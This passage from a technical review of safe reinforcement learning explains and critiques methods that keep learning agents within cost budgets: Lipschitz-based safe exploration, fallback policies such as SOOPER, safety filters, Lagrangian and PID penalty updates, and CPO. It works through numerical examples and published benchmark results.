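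The safety theorem assumes that the agent knows the initial safe set, the effect of every action, and the correct Lipschitz constant L. It also requires limits on the noise, but not a bound on an RKHS norm. Murali and colleagues consider a Lipschitz constant more intuitive to estimate from data than an RKHS norm bound. However, both the error bound and the certification rule depend on L, so a value that is too small undermines the safety guarantee through both.

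CoLSafe-MDP explores first and pursues reward afterwards. While exploring, it goes to the expander with the widest error bar, and it stops when all the error bars in its safe set are narrow enough. A second theorem limits how far the final policy's reward can fall below that of the best safe policy. With the settings above and a discount factor of 0.99, this limit is more than 16 units. If the reward per step is at most 1, the maximum discounted total is 100, so the theorem allows a considerable loss.

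The experiments compare CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, an algorithm based on Gaussian processes from Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. On a 20 × 20 grid with random safety values, neither algorithm violated the constraint, and their best rewards were similar. The results on the Martian terrain differed more:

| | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
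| Violations | 0 | 1 |
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The theory predicts this difference in speed. The safety results are weaker evidence, because Murali and colleagues do not say how many runs they made or whether they checked that L = 0.08 holds on this terrain. They also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times as many as SNO-MDP, but these cannot all be different cells, because the grid has only 1,600 and a sixth of them are unsafe. They also ran SNO-MDP with an option that stops expanding the safe set early.

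### When the agent does not know where its actions lead

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP assume that the agent knows the effect of every action and has to learn which states are safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies the reverse problem, where the agent can recognise an unsafe state but does not know exactly where its actions lead. The agent's model lists several possible next states for each state-action pair, and the true next state must be among them.

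A feasible zone is a set of state–action pairs that the agent can use indefinitely without leaving the safe states. Every state in the zone must satisfy the safety constraint, and every state that a pair in the zone could lead to must also have an action in the zone. With a more accurate model, each pair has fewer possible next states, so more pairs meet this condition and the zone is larger. A larger zone lets the agent collect more data, which makes the model more accurate.

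The safe equilibrium exploration (SEE) algorithm alternates between computing a feasible zone and refining its model. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, then tries every state-action pair in that zone and observes the true next state for each. It then uses the Lipschitz constant to rule out some of the possible next states for pairs outside the zone.

Suppose the agent has learned that one action takes it to position 3. A second action, at distance 1 from the first, could lead to any position from 1 to 7, and positions above 5 are unsafe. If L = 2, the two outcomes can differ by at most 2, so the second action must lead to a position from 1 to 5. The agent can add this action to the zone if it has a safe way to continue from each of those positions. If the user enters L = 3, position 6 remains possible and the agent can't add the action.

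Yang and colleagues proved that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less accurate. With finitely many states and actions, the process must stop at an equilibrium, where the zone can't be expanded using the current model and more data from inside the zone wouldn't improve that model. They also proved that some continuity assumption is necessary, because the agent must learn about state-action pairs outside the zone using only data from inside it.

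The equilibrium may leave out pairs that are in fact safe. Yang and colleagues measured how much it leaves out in three small simulated tasks, none of which had any violations. SEE found the entire feasible zone for an object moving along a line, about 96% of it for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. In the task with the moving object, the true Lipschitz constant is 1.73, and the result depended heavily on the value they entered:

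| L entered | Rounds before SEE stopped | Share of the feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating L by 16% therefore stopped exploration almost completely. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high estimate of L and lowering it until the agent can explore, without going below the true value. A user who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop.

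SEE's performance also depends on the initial model. In the same task, the agent began with exact knowledge of what happens near the resting position. Without that knowledge, SEE found only 0.04% of the zone. SEE assumes that the agent can start from any state it chooses, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but often impossible for a real machine.

### Limits of scale

All of these algorithms work through a list of settings or states, and the list grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 50 values per parameter has 2,500 points for two parameters, 125,000 for three and more than 15 billion for six. Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt and its close relatives impractical above about three dimensions. They propose a version of LoSBO that searches a continuous space and can handle more parameters. This version drops the separate search for expanders. Like LoSBO,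 it has a proof of safety but no proof that it will find the best reachable setting.

CoLSafe-MDP solves a different part of the problem by keeping the computation per measurement from growing as data accumulate, though it still stores totals for every state. It also needs more measurements than SNO-MDP because it expands its safe set more cautiously. The computation saved is not worth the extra measurements if each one requires driving a real rover across unfamiliar ground.

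SEE requires the most computation. Removing every next state that the Lipschitz constant rules out is NP-hard, so Yang and colleagues use an approximation that may leave some of them in the model. Even with this approximation, the worst-case computation grows with the cube of the number of state–action pairs. The task with the moving object has 6,355 pairs, and adding a state variable with 41 values would multiply the worst-case computation by 41³, or about 69,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that neural networks could replace the lists in larger problems, but they have not tested this.

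## How do fallback policies and safety filters protect a learning agent?

Before each action, an agent with a trusted fallback policy only has to assess whether the fallback could still keep the cost within budget afterwards, so it does not need a list of every safe state. Because this assessment involves only one known policy, it is feasible even for agents with far too many sensors and joints for the grids used by SafeOpt or SafeMDP. A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and changes any that might be unsafe.

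### When SOOPER hands over

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, starts with a fallback that is safe but earns little reward. Engineers might train one in an inaccurate simulator or on recorded data. As it learns, the agent builds a model that predicts the next state for each state s and action a, with an uncertainty σ(s, a). It uses this model to forecast the cost of taking an action and then following the fallback:

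Q(s, a) = E[Σ γ^k (c_k + λσ_k)].

Here k counts the steps from now, c_k is the predicted cost at each step, σ_k is the model's uncertainty at that step, and λ is a fixed multiplier. The term λσ_k makes the forecast pessimistic. Ideally, the agent would find the worst environment that fits its data, but that search is intractable. Wendl and colleagues proved that if λ is large enough, the forecast is at least as high as the cost in that worst environment.

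At step t, the learned policy proposes an action a_t. The agent takes it only if

C_t + γ^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d,

where C_t is the discounted cost so far in the episode and d is the budget. Otherwise the fallback takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the robot car has its usual budget of 25, and ignore discounting to keep the arithmetic simple. An episode might go like this:

| Step | Cost so far | Predicted cost from here | Allowance for model error | Total | Who acts |
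|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 18 | learned policy |
| 300 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 21 | learned policy |
| 449 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 24 | learned policy |
| 450 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 26 | fallback |

At step 450, the learned policy proposes driving through an unfamiliar gap between two hazards. The predicted cost has not changed, but the prediction is less certain at the gap, so the total exceeds the budget of 25 and the fallback drives the car for the rest of the episode. If the fallback's true expected cost from there is 7, the car finishes with an average cost of 21, which is 4 below the budget because the estimate was pessimistic. Once data from other episodes reduce the uncertainty allowance at the gap from 5 to 2, the total in the same situation is 23 and the car may drive through.

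The theorem requires a very large λ. Its formula is

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β/σ_w,

where C̄ is at least the highest possible cost per step, n is the number of state dimensions, β is the multiplier on the model's error bars and σ_w is the size of the noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is 5,940. Even if the predicted cost were zero, a constant uncertainty of 0.00005 would give a forecast of 5,940 × 0.00005 × 100 = 29.7, and the car would hand over at the first step. Wendl and colleagues tried several values of λ on one simulated task. Lower values earned more reward, and higher ones kept the cost within budget more consistently.

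### Why the handover comes in time

The safety proof works because each test includes the expected cost of following the fallback from the next step onward. In the example, the total of 24 at step 449 included the cost of following the fallback from step 450, so when the next test failed, the car could switch immediately and still expect to finish within 25. At the first step, the fallback is within budget by assumption, and the same argument applies at every later step. The proof holds only if the fallback stays in control once it has taken over, because the forecast is based on that assumption.

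Each test averages over the possible next states, which is why the theorem limits only the expected cost of an episode.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous, with known constants.
- The user knows a bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics.
- The fallback satisfies the constraint in every environment that the agent considers possible at the start, such as every level of wheel slip that the designers allowed for.

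The agent's model must also be calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its error bars contain the true dynamics in all episodes.

The fallback does not have to be safe from every state. If it tends to crash in narrow corridors, the forecast cost of entering one is high and the agent stays out. However, a poor fallback limits what the agent can learn. The fourth assumption also requires that, from any state, the fallback incur no more cost than the best feasible policy. If this condition fails, SOOPER converges only to the best policy that always leaves the fallback able to finish within budget.

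### Learning to rely less on the fallback

SOOPER improves its policy by training it inside the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the handover rule would apply, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned. This rewards behaviour that earns more than the fallback without triggering it. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the agent to collect data that shrinks the allowance for model error. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the agent continued to incur high costs on two tasks, because its training no longer penalised behaviour that triggers the fallback.

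A second theorem bounds the agent's regret over N episodes by a term of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ is the most information the agent's data could give about the dynamics. The average regret per episode therefore goes to zero if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). The bound also limits how long the agent can perform badly while it explores.

SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced in 2021, also ends training episodes when a backup policy intervenes. According to Wendl and colleagues, its performance guarantee holds only if these interventions become rare, and SAILR has no formal conditions that ensure this. They compared SAILR with SOOPER on a navigation task after halving the size of the goal. Both algorithms started from a policy trained on the larger goal, but SAILR's backup was a hand-written braking rule, while SOOPER's was the trained policy. SAILR satisfied the constraint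 but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The main experiments covered five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback on altered dynamics, such as different friction or motor strength, and then let SOOPER learn on the true dynamics. They compared it with SAILR and with two standard methods for solving CMDPs, CRPO and Primal-Dual, which do not guarantee safety during learning. Every method started from the same policy and was trained five times on each task.

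SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On tasks where another method also did so, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. A violation here means that the average cost over a batch of 128 episodes exceeded the budget. This definition matches the theorem but would not reveal single episodes that went over.

SOOPER also stayed within budget when it learned from camera images, and when its fallback came from two million recorded steps instead of a simulator. Wendl and colleagues also added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. SOOPER still satisfied the constraint on every task, even though this noise is not Gaussian and the fallback had not trained with it. When they added the handover rule to CRPO, it learned safely, but more slowly than SOOPER and with less reward. This suggests that the rule provides the safety and the early endings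 help performance.

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second and responds with a delay. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a safety cost proportional to the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. The fallback came from a simulator based on the physics of the car. Over five training runs, SOOPER learned to earn roughly twice the fallback's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout. It also did so in a second set of five runs with a fallback trained on about ten minutes of real driving.

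The theorem does not strictly cover these runs, because they used a group of neural networks as the model and the disagreement between the networks' predictions as σ.

### Choosing a safe policy before each episode

SOOPER can try a policy that would be unsafe on its own, because the fallback can interrupt it. Two related algorithms cannot interrupt a policy this way, so they must find a safe one before the episode begins.

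As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, applied the logic of SafeOpt to whole policies. ActSafe starts with a set of policies known to be safe and learns a model of the dynamics. For each policy π′ in the set, it computes P(π′), the highest expected cost in any environment that fits the data. It then adds a new policy π if

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much the expected cost can differ between the two policies. If P(π′) is 15 and the budget is 25, ActSafe can add any policy with D ≤ 10.

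ActSafe first spends a fixed number of episodes expanding the set of policies it considers safe. In each episode, it runs the safe policy whose path through the environment is most uncertain, ignoring reward. It then maximises reward within the enlarged set. If the dynamics and cost are Lipschitz continuous, the noise is Gaussian, the RKHS norm bound is correct and the initial policies are safe, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. After enough episodes, the final policy's expected reward is also within ε of the best that ActSafe could safely reach.

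Expansion under this rule is extremely slow for long episodes, because D is calculated as if a small difference in action could affect the cost of all later steps. For an episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of at most 1 per step, a noise level of 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the dynamics, D is already about 10 when two policies differ by 0.000001 in every action. The number of exploratory episodes in the theorem also contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that term by 64.

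The practical version drops D and accepts a policy if its pessimistic cost estimate under the current model is within budget. With a Gaussian process as the model, this version incurred no cost while exploring two small tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. When As and colleagues removed the pessimism and used only the average prediction, the agent earned more reward but became unsafe.

As and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on Safety Gym tasks with camera images. Over ten training runs per task, it broke the constraint much less than the other algorithms and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. However, every agent began with 200,000 steps of data collection, equal to 200 full episodes of the car task, in which safety did not count. The results therefore measure only how safely the agents explored afterwards.

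In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested policies against a finite number of possible environments instead of searching for the worst one. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and adjusts them as data arrive so that each stays inside the model's error bars. Before each episode, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is at most d − Δ in all M versions.

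The proof requires at least one version to be within ζ of the truth everywhere, and the margin Δ covers the remaining difference. SBSRL then satisfies the constraint in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ. This guarantee assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the RKHS norm bound B is correct, and that some policy satisfies the constraint with slack in every environment allowed by B.

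Guaranteeing that one version is close enough can take an enormous number of samples:

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ))).

Here n is the number of state dimensions and φ is a term that grows as ζ shrinks. With n = 4 and δ = 0.05, SBSRL would need about 9,000 versions for B = 2 and more than 200 trillion for B = 4, even if φ were zero. A large ζ would keep φ small but require a large margin, because Δ grows with ζ and with the square of the episode length. Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

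SBSRL makes the agent explore by requiring each policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. By contrast, SOOPER's bonus for uncertain states needs tuning, and ActSafe ignores reward while it explores. SBSRL's requirement has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it, and exploration stops if no safe policy can, because the agent then has little left to learn. On the pendulum task, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes before pursuing reward.

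SBSRL with Gaussian processes satisfied the constraint at every iteration of five training runs on the pendulum and on the cart. A version that checked the constraint only on the average prediction violated it on both tasks. Vignola and colleagues then used neural networks to train a race car at 60 Hz, starting from recorded real driving. In three runs, SBSRL improved on its initial policy and satisfied the constraint, while a version that used the average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

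### Filtering single actions

The hard guarantees at the top of the scale from Krasowski and colleagues come from safety filters, in which a verifier approves or rejects each action. Krasowski and colleagues sort these filters into three types by how they handle rejected actions.

Action replacement replaces an unapproved action with an approved one, which may be random or chosen by a fallback policy. Action projection finds the approved action closest to the one the agent proposed. Action masking lets the agent choose only from approved actions. With a short list of actions, masking sets the probability of each unapproved action to zero and scales up the others. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed squeezing the whole range of actions into the approved range.

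Suppose the car can steer from −1 to 1, but the verifier currently approves only values from −0.4 to 0.4:

| Filter | Agent proposes 0.9 | Agent proposes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, random | any value from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Replacement, fallback | the fallback's choice, such as 0 | 0.3 |
| Projection | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Masking | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Projection often uses a predictive filter, which searches for a short plan that starts with an action close to the one the agent proposed and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the filter finds no such plan at the next step, the system follows the rest of the previous plan. As in SOOPER, the agent only takes actions that leave it a safe way to continue.

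Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They combined each filter with five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. None of the filtered agents violated the safety constraint, while the unfiltered ones continued to violate it after their performance had levelled off. The result confirms that the filters worked as designed, but the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded range that the verifier assumed, so the experiments did not test larger disturbances.

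On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least often. Subtracting a penalty from the reward after each intervention improved both replacement and projection and raised their average reward above that of the unfiltered agents. Krasowski and colleagues also found that replacement was the easiest type to implement for continuous actions.

The verifier is the hardest part of the filter to build. It requires the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, and the method in this benchmark includes a conversion step that takes too much computation for systems with many dimensions.

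### Does filtering cost performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect filter does not lower the reward an agent can eventually achieve, although researchers have often assumed that filters do. The proof applies to tasks in which the probability of failure must be exactly zero. An action is safe if the system can avoid failure forever afterwards. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

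A perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. Since the filter makes every policy safe, no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy. If an agent trains with the filter and comes within ε of the highest reward possible with it, the agent is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided it keeps the same filter after training. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, an environment that does not change over time, and a starting state where safety is possible.

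A filter that is too strict can still reduce performance. Suppose a rover can safely descend slopes of up to 20 degrees, but its filter blocks everything above 10. If the only route to the best ground crosses a 15-degree slope, the rover will never reach that ground. The theorem also gives no guarantee about how quickly the agent learns. It compares the agent only with safe policies, so an unfiltered agent may still earn more reward by taking dangerous shortcuts.

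Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They could not compute a perfect filter because the exact method fails beyond about six continuous state dimensions, and the car has more than 40 observations. So they used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a neural network that estimates whether a state is safe. They tested two filters. One relied on the network's estimate, while the other simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback and allowed the action only if the car reached a safe state, such as a standstill.

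The agent whose filter simulated the outcome never crossed a wall or hit a pillar in five training runs on each of two tasks. The agent whose filter relied on the neural estimate sometimes did, but less often than agents trained with either of two unfiltered algorithms. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final reward of the unfiltered ones. On the task of circling quickly inside a square wall, the agent with the simulating filter also learned fastest, probably because it wasted less time on crashes. That filter needs an accurate simulation of the car, which is easy to provide when the car itself is simulated. The violation counts also exclude any violations during the filter's earlier training.

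Even if a filter does not lower the best possible reward, it can make that reward harder to find. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analysed a problem they call action aliasing. Suppose the approved steering limit is 0.4 and the best action is 0.1. If the agent proposes 0.5 or 0.9, projection changes both to 0.4 and both earn the same reward. The agent cannot tell from that reward that 0.5 is closer to the best action, or that it should steer less.

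How much this matters depends on where the filter is placed. Many algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, which measures how a small change in the action would affect the expected reward. If the filter is the last layer of the policy's neural network, the gradient passes through the projection and loses its component in the direction that the projection corrects, which in the steering example leaves a gradient of zero. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent uses a learned estimate of future reward instead. The true reward is just as flat beyond 0.4, but the estimate is approximate and may not be.

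Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is inside or outside the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so that proposing 0.9 incurs a larger penalty than proposing 0.5 and the agent learns to steer less. With a suitable penalty, putting the filter inside the policy worked as well as or better than putting it outside in a range of environments.

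Aliasing may also help explain why projection without a penalty did significantly worse than replacement in the quadrotor benchmark. Random replacement spreads the corrected actions over the whole approved range, while projection puts them all on the edge of that range.

### Training with a filter and deploying without one

An agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it. If the filter makes a safe and an unsafe action have the same effect during training, the agent has no reason to prefer the safe one, and it may steer into a wall once the filter is gone. To avoid this problem, Oh and colleagues keep the filter in place after training.

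CBF-RL, a method that Lizhi Yang, Aaron Ames and colleagues introduced in 2025, filters an agent's actions using a control barrier function, whose value is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter limits how fast this value may fall, in proportion to its current size. For example, if the value is a robot's distance from a wall and the limit is that distance multiplied by 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second from half a metre. CBF-RL corrects actions in this way during training and also adjusts the reward to favour actions that need no correction, so that the policy itself learns to slow down.

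Yang, Ames and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in simulation with this method. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Removing the filter saves computation and avoids abrupt corrections, but it leaves nothing to check the neural network's actions. The evidence that the deployed robot is safe therefore comes entirely from experiments.

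## How do methods without guarantees work, and how well do they do?

Filters and fallback policies need something trustworthy before learning starts, such as a verifier or a safe policy, but many algorithms don't. These algorithms let the agent break the constraint, measure by how much, and change its training so that later policies violate it less. Ray and colleagues noted a basic limit of this approach: agents that learn without a model or past data "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

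### A penalty that adjusts itself

A fixed penalty for unsafe steps is hard to set. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot earned a high reward but had very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They look for the policy that solves

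max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where λ is the weight on cost, also called the Lagrange multiplier. The inner minimum enforces the budget. If a policy costs less than d, the bracket is negative, so the minimum is at λ = 0 and the policy keeps its full reward. If it costs more than d, raising λ lowers the value without limit. The policy with the highest value is therefore the feasible policy with the highest expected reward.

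In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and then it updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_c − d)),

where K_I is a learning rate. The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

The robot car with a budget of 25 shows what can go wrong. Let λ start at 0, let K_I be 0.04, and assume that each policy update changes the average cost per episode by 10(1 − λ). Without a penalty, the cost then rises by 10 per update as the car learns to drive faster. At λ = 1, the penalty exactly cancels this rise. The car starts with an average cost of 50:

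| Update | Average cost | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 40 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 24 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 0 |
| 9 | 21 | 0 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.24 |
| 11 | 39 | 0.79 |

By update 4 the car is within budget, but λ is still more than twice as large as it needs to be, because it grew over three violations. The car becomes so cautious that its cost falls to zero. λ then drops to zero as well, the cost climbs again, and at update 10 the car is back over budget.

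The code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for an open-source library, starts λ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035. If the average episode cost is 50, the update above would raise λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876. The code also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large λ does not change the policy too much. At λ = 0.876, reward has 53% of the weight in the next update and cost has 47%.

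In theory, some fixed value of λ would make this adjustment unnecessary, but nobody knows it in advance. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per weight. The best weight depended heavily on the task and the budget. The search took 2,000 training runs, so it is no help to someone who wants to avoid violations on a real machine.

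### Damping the oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the oscillation to the update rule. The rule makes the weight λ depend on the sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. So λ keeps rising as long as the cost is over budget, even if the cost is already falling fast.

Changing the penalty weight λ more slowly would not solve the problem. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge to a feasible policy already assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, but as Stooke and colleagues pointed out, the agent may then run many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

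They replaced the rule with a PID controller, a standard device for holding a quantity such as temperature at a chosen level. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ = J_c − d is the current excess over the budget, which is negative when the agent is within budget. I is the running sum of these excesses, reset to zero whenever it would become negative. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The user chooses the three coefficients, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

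If we add a proportional term with K_P = 0.08 to the car example, the first update gives λ = 0.08 × 25 + 0.04 × 25 = 3. The cost falls from 50 to 30 and then to 24. At that point Δ is slightly negative and λ has already fallen to 1.08, so the car does not become overcautious. Its cost never falls below 23, and it settles at 25.

The derivative term can raise the weight before a violation. If the cost rises from 10 to 20 in one update, a K_D of 0.05 adds 0.5 to the weight while the car is still within budget.

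Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow overshoot in most Safety Gym environments when they used the ordinary rule. They scored each training run by how far its cost exceeded the budget in total, and averaged four runs per setting. In all four environments they studied in detail, adding a proportional term reduced this total for every K_I below 0.1. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. In an environment with a four-legged robot called Doggo, the derivative term also prevented overshoot.

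A controller can't prevent every violation, since a car that starts at a cost of 50 is over budget before the controller acts. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and shows that the ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its own. All its experiments are in simulation.

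### Safety critics and recovery policies

A safety critic is a neural network that estimates Q_c(s, a), the future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Lagrangian methods that reuse old data usually train one alongside a similar network for reward, Q_r. The policy then learns to choose actions for which Q_r − λQ_c is high, as *SGPC* (2026) describes. A critic can also be used to correct individual actions. The Unrolling Safety Layer, one of the methods benchmarked in *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), shifts each proposed action in the direction that reduces the estimated cost. For example, if the critic predicts a cost of 30 for steering at 0.9, and the prediction falls by 20 for each unit that steering is reduced, then steering at 0.65 lowers the predicted cost to 25. This works only if the critic is accurate, and a critic needs examples of unsafe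 behaviour before it can recognise it. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) warns that methods that reuse old data tend to have biased value estimates.

A recovery policy is a second learned policy, trained only to keep future cost low. It takes over when the critic's estimate for a proposed action passes a threshold, and the main policy resumes when the danger is over. This resembles SOOPER's handover, but SOOPER assumes that its fallback is safe from the start, while a recovery policy has to be learned and may perform badly when the agent first needs it. The critic may also trigger the recovery policy too late, for example when the car is already sliding towards a hazard and no action would stop it. Ray and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, mention a related method that learns a "reverse" policy to check that the agent can still return to where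 it came from.

### CPO and its bound

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, falls on the border between methods with and without guarantees. A theorem bounds the constraint violation after every update, but the bound is too loose to be useful, and the code only approximates the update in the theorem.

A Lagrangian method carries its weight over from one update to the next, whereas CPO calculates a new one each time. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within budget. To count as close, a policy's action probabilities must have an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most δ between them and the current policy's. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

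CPO predicts the new policy's cost from data that the current policy π_k has collected. The cost advantage A(s, a) is the extra future cost the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows π_k, compared with following π_k all along. The predicted cost is

J_c(π_k) + E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ),

where the average is over states that π_k visits and actions that the new policy would take there. This prediction can be wrong because the new policy will visit other states.

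Achiam and colleagues proved that the error is at most 2γεD/(1 − γ)². Here D is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities (the total variation distance), and ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. The limit on divergence ensures that D is at most √(δ/2). Since 2√(δ/2) = √(2δ), and the predicted cost is at most d, the new policy satisfies

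J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the added term is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400ε. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The theorem is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.07. One state where the new policy's choice leads to one extra unsafe step is enough to make ε about 1.

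The experiments in the CPO paper used γ = 0.995, which makes the bound even looser. The added term is then about 5,630ε, while the highest possible discounted cost is 200.

A smaller δ would tighten the bound, but it would have to be impractically small. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, reducing the added term to 1 would require a δ of about 0.000000005, two million times smaller than the value above. Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that adds an error allowance to the predicted cost before comparing it with the budget. If the first policy is feasible, this update keeps all later policies feasible. They did not use it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

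### From the theorem to the code

The theorem assumes that the algorithm solves each update exactly. The code approximates it in several ways:

- It treats reward and cost as linear functions of the policy's parameters, and the divergence as a quadratic one.
- It estimates the current cost and all gradients from a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 steps.
- It estimates advantages with neural networks.
- It uses an approximate method, conjugate gradients, to avoid inverting a very large matrix.
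- It shortens each step until the constraints appear to hold, but it checks them only on the sampled data.

Sometimes the approximate problem has no solution, because no policy close enough to the current one appears to meet the budget. CPO then takes a step that only reduces cost. The bound applies only to updates that solve the original problem, so it does not cover this step.

To compensate for these errors, Achiam and colleagues made the constraint stricter. In most of their experiments, they trained a neural network to estimate the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, and added this probability to the cost of each step.

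"Constrained Policy Optimization" also compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same kind of policy update. The tasks were to run in a circle inside a safe zone or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. In every environment, across five or ten runs, CPO kept the cost close to its limit. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In one task, it kept a four-legged robot roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, around update 350. The cost then rose faster than the method could adjust the weight on it. In most environments, these comparisons used the stricter cost, which includes predicted failures, so the results don't directly count real failures.

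### The Safety Gym results

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, who included Achiam, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested CPO and two Lagrangian methods in 18 Safety Gym environments, which combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of unsafe objects. The Lagrangian methods built on PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that limit how much the policy changes at each update. Ray and colleagues trained every algorithm three times in each environment and divided its scores by those of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost:

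| Algorithm | Return | Violation at the end | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The violation column measures how far the average cost at the end of training exceeded the budget of 25. CPO's score of 0.593 means that its excess averaged 59% of PPO's. Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate to counting only the cost above the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk whether or not they exceed a threshold.

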